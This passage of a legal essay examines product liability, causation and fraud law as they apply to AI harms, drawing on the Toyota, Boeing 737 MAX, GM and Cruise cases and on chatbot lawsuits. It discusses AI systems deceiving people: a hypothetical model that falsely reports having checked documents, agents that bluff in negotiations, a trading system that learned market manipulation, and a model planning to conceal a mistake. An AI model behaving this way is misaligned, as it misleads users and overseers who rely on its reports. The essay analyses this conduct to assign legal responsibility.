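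Random assignment would deal with the first of these problems. In a four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers had not assigned how much each person used it. Every group also had the chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without one. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that a single flattering conversation can change how people intend to behave in a conflict, but this falls far short of showing that it can lead to a death.

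The evidence makes it plausible that chatbots worsen delusions in some vulnerable people, but none of these studies gives a relative risk for suicide. At a suicide rate of nine per 100,000 people a year, a standard calculation shows that an experiment would need about 50 million users, split between two versions of a chatbot for a month, to have a good chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.3. OpenAI has enough users, but it could not ethically give half of them a version that it suspected of causing deaths. It could more reasonably follow up users in comparisons of versions that it already runs for other reasons, and measure warning signs instead of deaths.

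### Finding a defect without naming the part: Toyota

Plaintiffs have sometimes won even when the mechanism was uncertain. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports that they had accelerated by themselves, citing floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick. Many drivers suspected the electronic throttle, so NHTSA asked NASA's engineers to look for an electronic cause.

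They spent ten months on it and analysed more than 280,000 lines of software. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic flaw capable of producing the large throttle openings behind dangerous high-speed incidents, but added that their failure to find proof did not mean it could not happen. The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful and announced that there was no electronic cause.

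In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard the case of Jean Bookout, whose 2005 Camry had sped off a highway exit in 2007 and crashed. Bookout was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the car's main memory could detect such errors. Barr could not show that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, because such a fault would leave no trace once the car was switched off. But the car had left long skid marks, which suggested she had been braking hard. The jury awarded a total of $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

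Earlier that month, in a federal case about another 2005 Camry, Judge James Selna had allowed a claim to go to trial although the plaintiff could not identify the precise software fault. Lawyers call this reasoning inference from malfunction. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* permits it if a product defect ordinarily causes that kind of accident and the accident was not solely the result of other causes. The simplest example is a new car whose brakes fail on its first drive. This rule is more generous to plaintiffs than the one in *Ledesma*, where the Texas Supreme Court required proof of a specific defect in the truck's axle.

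This kind of inference can help prove that a chatbot was defective. A chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm has plainly gone wrong, and a jury doesn't need to know which weights or training examples were responsible. The inference doesn't help much in proving that the defect caused the death, because suicide doesn't ordinarily result from a defective product and every case has other possible causes. In Bookout's case, by contrast, once the jury accepted that the throttle had stuck open, the crash needed little further explanation.

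### Newer rules on proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and counts medically recognised psychological damage as an injury. Its preamble excludes information as such, so European courts may have the same difficulty separating design from content as the court in *Garcia*.

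Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but they get help with each stage of the argument:

- If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds.
- The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
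- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant has shown them to be likely.

A company can rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble's example is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

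In a case like *Raine*, the rules on disclosure and defects would help a family most. They would let the family demand the results of safety tests and records of changes to the model's rules, and would penalise a company that withheld them. The presumption about causation would help less, because the family would first have to persuade the court that suicide is the kind of harm such a defect typically causes. That again raises the question of general causation, on which the evidence is thin.

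California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. It would not affect OpenAI's main arguments in *Raine*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026, goes further on the status of AI but not on causation. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote it for US states to adopt. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product even when a company delivers it as a service. It would also treat harmful outputs as the product of the model, whether or not anyone foresaw them, which would remove the distinction that Garcia's lawyers had to work around. Defendants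 would probably object that this makes them liable for speech. The Florida court had said only that it was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

Under the bill, the developer would also count as the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning and changes to a system prompt would not count as substantial alterations. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If records for the relevant period were missing, a court could infer that they would have supported the claim of a defect. Such a record-keeping rule might have shortened the plaintiffs' long search for data in the Tesla case. But families would still have to prove proximate cause without the help of a presumption.

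### Who should bear the uncertainty

Critics argue that presuming causation makes developers pay for harm they did not cause. The arithmetic partly supports them, because if the relative risk really is 1.3, a court that presumed causation for all 130 users in the example would be wrong about 100 of them. The right to rebut the presumption gives developers only limited protection. A developer can use test results to show that its model was not defective, but it is no better able than the family to show what the person who died would otherwise have done.

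Supporters can reply that the ordinary rule is inaccurate too. Suppose each case is worth $1 million and the courts have only the statistics to go on:

| Rule | RR of 1.3: 130 cases, 30 caused by the product | RR of 3: 300 cases, 200 caused by the product |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff must show more than 50% | $0 | $300 million |
| The court presumes causation and the developer can't rebut it | $130 million | $300 million |
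| The developer pays each person in proportion to the probability | $30 million | $200 million |

Under the ordinary rule, the developer pays nothing for 30 injuries it caused when the relative risk is low, and pays for 100 injuries it did not cause when the relative risk is high. Only proportional payment gets the total right in both cases. Britain uses a version of it for nuclear workers with cancer, paying a quarter of full compensation when the probability of causation is between 20% and 30%, and the full amount from 50%. However, proportional payment gives too little to people the product harmed and also compensates people it did not harm. It also requires a reliable estimate of relative risk, which radiation researchers have spent decades working out and chatbot researchers do not yet have.

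The stronger argument for shifting the burden of proof to the developer is that it can do more to reduce the uncertainty. OpenAI can compare versions of its model across millions of users, while a bereaved family has one transcript. That justifies making the developer disclose its evidence, and presuming a defect if it won't. It is a weaker reason to presume that the defect caused a particular death, because disclosure can't reveal what that person would otherwise have done. If companies couldn't realistically rebut such a presumption, they might also end every conversation in which someone mentions suicide, even with people the chatbot would have persuaded to get help.

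## Fraud and flaws that nobody knowingly hid: the Boeing 737 MAX prosecution and AI safety claims

Prosecutors who allege fraud must prove that someone at the company lied, unlike the families suing over chatbots, so fraud law is hard to use against a flaw that nobody knew about. It can be hard to use even when investigators understand the flaw well, as they do with the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's flight-control software, which contained no learned model, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two employees had deceived a regulator about that software, but a jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

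### What fraud requires

In a typical civil suit for fraud, the plaintiff has to prove five elements:

- the defendant made a false statement of material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable person's decision;
- the defendant had scienter, the guilty state of mind that fraud requires, which is usually knowledge that the statement is false or reckless disregard of its truth;
- the defendant meant the plaintiff to rely on the statement;
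- the plaintiff did rely on it, and reasonably;
- the plaintiff suffered a loss as a result.

A half-truth can count as a false statement if what it leaves out makes it misleading.

The classic case on scienter is *Derry v. Peek* (1889). The directors of an English tramway company told investors it had the right to run trams by steam. That right depended on government consent, which the directors assumed they would get. The government mostly refused, and the company failed. The House of Lords found no fraud because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote, however poor their reasons. They would have been liable if they had not believed it or had not cared whether it was true.

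Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay point out that a reckless person is aware of the risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent person should have been aware of it.

Courts also treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) gives the Supreme Court's test from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that something is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

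Under the American Law Institute's older statement of tort law, a speaker also has scienter if they know they lack the confidence or evidence that their statement implies. Someone making a safety claim can therefore commit fraud by misrepresenting how much they know, even if they don't know about the flaw itself.

Criminal fraud does not require every element of civil fraud. Wire fraud is a scheme to get money or property by deception, using electronic communications. It requires intent to defraud but no actual loss. Conspiracy to defraud the United States covers agreements to obstruct a government agency's work by deceit.

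### What investigators found about the crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. Both aircraft had MCAS, software that Boeing added because the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. It activated based on readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

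In both crashes, the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high, and MCAS repeatedly forced it down. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was off by about 21 degrees, and mechanics had fitted it the day before without detecting the error. In 2019, Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, the absence of MCAS from manuals and training, and mistakes by maintenance staff and the crew.

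The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail. The comparison is fairly close to a matched control and suggests that the pilots' response was a but-for cause of the crash. But an accurate sensor would also have prevented the crash, as would software that checked one sensor against the other, so the faulty sensor and the missing check were but-for causes too.

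Investigators disagreed more about the Ethiopian crash. In their 2022 report, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and attributed the bad sensor reading to an electrical fault. American investigators agreed about MCAS but thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. They also thought the report paid too little attention to the crew.

The certification process had failed as well. During development, Boeing extended MCAS from high-speed manoeuvres to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far in one step. An international panel of aviation authorities found that separate groups at the FAA, the American regulator, had received information about these changes in fragments.

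### What prosecutors charged

According to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, the Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not with designing a dangerous aircraft. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about the changes to MCAS. The group decided how much training pilots of older 737s would need to fly the MAX. Boeing wanted that training to be a short computer course because simulator time would cost its customers money.

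The best-known evidence of knowledge was a message that Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, sent to a colleague in November 2016. He had found MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator, and wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". An unknowing falsehood is not fraud, so prosecutors concentrated on what he did next. They alleged that he kept the discovery from the evaluators and later asked them to leave MCAS out of their report.

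On the day it was charged, Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop the case if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal penalty. The agreement also recorded that other Boeing employees had told some FAA officials, but not the evaluators, about the expanded software.

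Forkner went on trial in March 2022 for wire fraud, with the airlines that bought the aircraft as the alleged victims. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed about MCAS and that the message described a faulty simulator. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours. The verdict shows how hard it can be to prove what one person understood, even with a message like his as evidence. It doesn't strictly contradict Boeing's admission, because the charges differed and Boeing had settled without making prosecutors prove their case.

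The families still had to show that the deception had harmed them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the trial court held in October 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them. Judge Reed O'Connor reasoned that honest disclosure would have led to better training, and that better-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. The Fifth Circuit goes further and describes pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes as the cause of both crashes. The deception did its harm through that unfamiliarity, but this explanation leaves out much of what the Indonesian investigators listed. Relying on one sensor was at least as direct a cause, and a fraud charge could cover it only if someone lied about it.

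The case ended without a conviction. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal that December. The department then agreed not to prosecute, and in return Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. The Fifth Circuit refused to overturn this outcome in March 2026 and declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

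General Motors' 2015 agreement over its ignition switch followed a similar pattern. Prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. GM admitted that some staff knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, but it did not tell NHTSA until February 2014. In the meantime, dealers sold used cars under a certification in which GM vouched for their ignition systems. GM paid $900 million, and a court dismissed the charges in 2018 after the company complied with the agreement. Prosecutors charged no employees. The switch had been dangerous for about a decade by 2012, but the concealment GM admitted began only when particular people understood why it was dangerous.

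### One safety claim in four situations

Suppose an AI developer tells business customers, "Our model does not deceive users," and defines deception as giving a false account of what the model has done. The model sometimes reports that it has checked a document when it hasn't. Customers rely on the claim and lose money, so the only element of fraud in dispute is scienter, the required state of mind. The claim is fraudulent if the people responsible for it know about the flaw, consciously disregard a serious risk that it exists, or know that they lack the evidence the claim implies they have.

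If no available test could have revealed the flaw, a developer that honestly believed the claim has not committed fraud, just as the tramway directors had not. The absolute wording could still cause trouble. Suppose the developer found no deception in 10,000 test conversations and promised that the model never deceives. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, or 3,000 deceptive conversations a day in a service that handles ten million. A developer that understood this would be claiming a certainty it knew it lacked. Prosecutors would probably not pursue such a case, but the developer could easily avoid the problem by reporting what it tested and what it found.

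A developer that chose not to test is harder to judge. If nobody thought of the risk, the failure is negligence at most. If engineers warned that the model was probably misreporting its work, and a manager cancelled the test so that nobody could confirm it, that is wilful blindness. Many real decisions would fall in between, such as skipping a test to meet a launch date. Gervais and Nay argue that courts may infer the guilty state of mind when developers deliberately decline to investigate how a system behaves under stress, even though tests are available. Their argument goes somewhat beyond *Global-Tech* unless the developer already believed the flaw was highly probable. A developer that put the chance at 20% would not meet that standard, though it might be reckless.

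Fraud is easier to prove if the case rests on what the developer's safety claim implies. Bathaee discusses an example from the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision, in which a company says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. The statement can mislead even if the belief is sincere, because investors expect the company to have made some inquiry first. *Omnicare* applied a securities law that does not require scienter, so it helps a plaintiff show that a claim is misleading but not that the developer committed fraud. For fraud, the plaintiff would also have to prove that the developer knew its claim implied tests it had not run. That is much easier to prove than knowledge of a hidden flaw, because a developer would almost certainly know that it had run no tests.

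The case for fraud is much stronger if tests did find warning signs and the developer left them out of its claim. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 test conversations contained false reports, and the executive who approved the claim had read the results. The executive might still have a defence, such as an honest belief that the grading software had made mistakes or that a later version had fixed the problem. Vague unease, like that of GPT-4o's testers, is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that any particular claim is false.

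If the developer discovers the flaw only after making the claim, it made the claim innocently but can't innocently repeat it to new customers. Prosecutors built their case against Forkner on this distinction. The developer can reasonably take some time to check a report of a flaw. If it confirms the flaw but leaves the claim on its website for another year, it knowingly deceives everyone who signs up in that year. Its duty to earlier customers is less clear, though those who renew are making a new decision based on a claim the developer now knows is false.

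### Whose knowledge counts

Under US federal law, a company is generally responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. One dishonest employee can therefore be enough to make the company criminally liable. Boeing's agreement concerned two such employees and recorded that senior management had not taken part.

In a large AI company, the researcher who sees the 40 false reports may never read the advertising, and the person who writes the advertising may never see the test results, so neither has lied. Gervais and Nay note that courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew and attributed all of it to the company. The leading case, from 1987, concerned a bank that failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals.

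Combining employees' knowledge makes sense for an offence like that, because the bank had all the facts it needed to file the report. It is much less convincing for fraud, where the wrong is dishonesty, because two employees can both be honest even if their combined knowledge shows that a claim was false. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the approach in 2010 in a case about false claims for government money. But if knowledge can't be combined, large companies benefit from poor communication. At GM, one engineer knew that the switch had changed while others were trying to explain why the airbags had stopped failing in newer cars. A reasonable compromise is to require one person with a guilty mind, but to count a manager who deliberately keeps test results from the people writing the claims as having one.

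A model can also act as if it intended to deceive when no person did. Bathaee imagines a trading program that has learned to make money by spreading false news and placing orders it then withdraws. Its designer asked only for profit and did not foresee either tactic, so nobody has the intent that laws against market manipulation require. Bathaee contrasts this with the conviction of Michael Coscia, a trader whose programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". A learned strategy may not reveal what the designer wanted in the way an ordinary program's instructions can.

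Bathaee's description of such systems as black boxes is somewhat dated. Developers can now rerun a model under different conditions and read the reasoning it writes out. Even if that reasoning is an unreliable guide to what the model intends, a developer has been warned once its staff read that the model plans to conceal a mistake.

Gervais and Nay would give AI behaviour more legal weight. They argue that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility, so courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some purposes and attribute it to the people and companies behind the system. They propose five factors for deciding when: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. In one of their experiments, an agent had to build a working server despite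 failures in files, permissions and settings, and it never switched to a different goal in 50 trials. In another, AI agents negotiating with each other used deception to get better terms.

These experiments are better evidence of what developers and deployers should expect than of intent. A company that knows its agents bluff in negotiations can't plausibly claim surprise when one bluffs a customer. But if the model's apparent intent counted as the company's scienter, the company would commit fraud every time its model deceived someone, even if every employee had tried to prevent it. That would impose liability without fault while implying that the company was dishonest. Gervais and Nay avoid this by treating the same conduct as intentional in civil suits but not in criminal cases, where they look for recklessness in the human decision to deploy the system.

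### Whether a complaint gives a company knowledge

Developers often learn of flaws from the people affected. In July 2026, a Delaware judge considered in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) whether such complaints could show what a company knew. Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots invented crimes and attributed them to him. He is suing for defamation, not fraud, but as a public figure he has to prove a similar state of mind: that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true.

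Starbuck first complained in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024 and sent notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit concerns 22 statements that he says the chatbots produced after both notices, between 14 August and 17 October 2025.

Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that Starbuck must eventually show that the people responsible for the statements had the guilty state of mind, and that knowledge elsewhere in Google would not be enough. But she thought the notices, which she had not seen, might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted. At this stage, Delaware requires only that success be conceivable. The ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence of what Google's staff knew, without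 deciding that a complaint gives a company knowledge. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier brought and dropped a similar suit against Meta.

Adams distinguished Starbuck's case from *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won in 2025 after both sides had gathered evidence. The plaintiff in *Walters* argued that OpenAI knew its chatbot could make things up. That general awareness was not enough, and the court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer would probably be false. Starbuck, by contrast, says he gave Google specific warnings.

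Adams also allowed Starbuck to rely, for now, on the chatbot's statement that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against people like him. That is very weak evidence, because a chatbot that produces false criminal records can also produce false statements about how it was built.

Courts require detailed allegations of fraud from the start, so a fraud plaintiff would usually need more than Starbuck did to get this far. Even so, his case suggests how a complaint might matter to the developer in the invented example. One customer's remark that the model lied, among thousands of other messages, would prove little, but a complaint with an example that engineers could reproduce would be hard to dismiss once it reached the person responsible for the claim.

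Fraud law also requires less of the developer than Starbuck asks of Google. Google argued that he should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, and preventing a model from inventing new falsehoods about someone may well be difficult. The developer in the example can avoid fraud without fixing its model, as long as it stops telling customers that the model never deceives.

### Whether the intent requirement suits AI

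A fraud conviction can send people to prison and end their careers, so there is a good case for reserving the charge for dishonesty. Other laws, including those on negligence and strict product liability, already cover honest mistakes. If every mistaken safety claim were fraud, developers would also have a strong reason to publish less about their tests.

Fraud law's requirement of knowing deception is no obstacle when people lie about AI. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's guide to such cases, describes the prosecution of Albert Saniger, who founded a shopping app called Nate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases without human help. They say that contractors in a Philippine call centre actually placed the orders, that the automation rate was "effectively zero", and that Saniger restricted access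 to the dashboard that tracked it. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and the case had not reached trial by June 2026. If the allegations are true, this is ordinary fraud involving AI.

The main objection is that the requirement can reward companies for not looking. Suppose a test costs $1 million, there is a 10% chance that it finds a serious flaw, and fixing the flaw would cost $50 million. Testing then costs $6 million on average. If the developer skips the test in good faith, it runs no risk of a fraud conviction. Now add a law that imposes a $200 million penalty for a false safety claim whatever the developer knew, and assume that an unfixed flaw has a 50% chance of coming to light:

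| | Average cost with fraud law alone | Average cost with a law that ignores intent |
|---|---|---|
| Test, and fix any flaw | $6 million | $6 million |
| Don't test | $0 | $10 million |

These figures are invented, and they leave out other reasons to test, such as keeping customers and avoiding product liability suits. Those reasons are often strong enough, and the doctrine of wilful blindness covers the most cynical refusals to test. But fraud law alone discourages testing, because a company that learns from a test that its safety claim is false can no longer repeat the claim innocently.

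Bathaee objects more broadly that laws requiring intent may stop working altogether when AI makes the decisions. Bathaee would adjust the standard to how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. Where an AI acts autonomously, proof of negligence could replace proof of intent, and in the most dangerous settings its user or creator would be liable regardless of fault. That is a sensible way to decide who pays for harm, but it works less well for fraud, because a fraud conviction is a public statement that someone was dishonest.

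### Recklessness, consumer law and duties to disclose

A recklessness standard would still require a guilty mind, but not proof that anyone had confirmed the flaw. Gervais and Nay expect recklessness to matter more as evidence about AI agents accumulates, because developers will find it harder to say they were unaware of the risks. But every developer already knows that models sometimes mislead people, and if that knowledge were enough, almost any release would be reckless. It would be fairer to compare the known risk with what the developer said. A developer that knows its model sometimes misreports its work can honestly say that the model makes mistakes, but if it promises that the model never deceives users, it disregards a known risk.

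A company can violate consumer-protection law without intending to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers, even if the company believed it. The agency also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so a developer that chose not to test its model can break the law by claiming the model is safe, even if the claim turns out to be true. Most states have similar laws, and Florida's does not require proof of intent to deceive. Florida's civil penalties do require a "wilful" violation, but the statute defines that to include cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

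Florida is also the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that the state's 83-page complaint, filed on 1 June 2026, describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Florida is seeking penalties that could run into billions of dollars and wants to hold OpenAI's Sam Altman personally liable. Where it relies on its deceptive-practices law, it can win without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to mislead the public. Altman's knowledge could still matter, because courts in similar federal cases have generally required some awareness of the deception before making an executive pay. If the state wants to prove that ChatGPT contributed to particular deaths, it will face the same problems of causation as the families.

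A company can avoid a deception case by making no safety claims, or only vague ones. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), written by lawyers who advise companies on such risks, recommends plain, non-technical language, partly because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. Its example is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Investors sued after one of Cruise's cars hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. The court held that calling the cars "fully driverless" could not support a claim, because investors would have understood it to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. But it let the suit proceed over the term "Level 4", which has a technical definition.

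Companies find it harder to stay silent when they have a duty to disclose. Cruise had publicly suggested that its car stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators an account of the crash. The court compared those records with the public statements and found the differences sufficient to allege both falsity and scienter. Cruise also admitted in 2024 that it had given NHTSA a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

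Several states now require disclosures from AI developers. From January 2027, New York will require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for incident reports. Connecticut's new law bears most directly on whose knowledge counts, because it requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk. An executive who receives that summary and then tells investors something different will find it hard to claim ignorance of the reported risks.

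These laws mostly concern catastrophic risks, and a developer can disclose only what it has found. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, but for risks that could affect society as a whole. If a model sometimes claims to have checked a document when it hasn't, that flaw could easily fall outside all of these duties, and the developer would decide whether to look for it.
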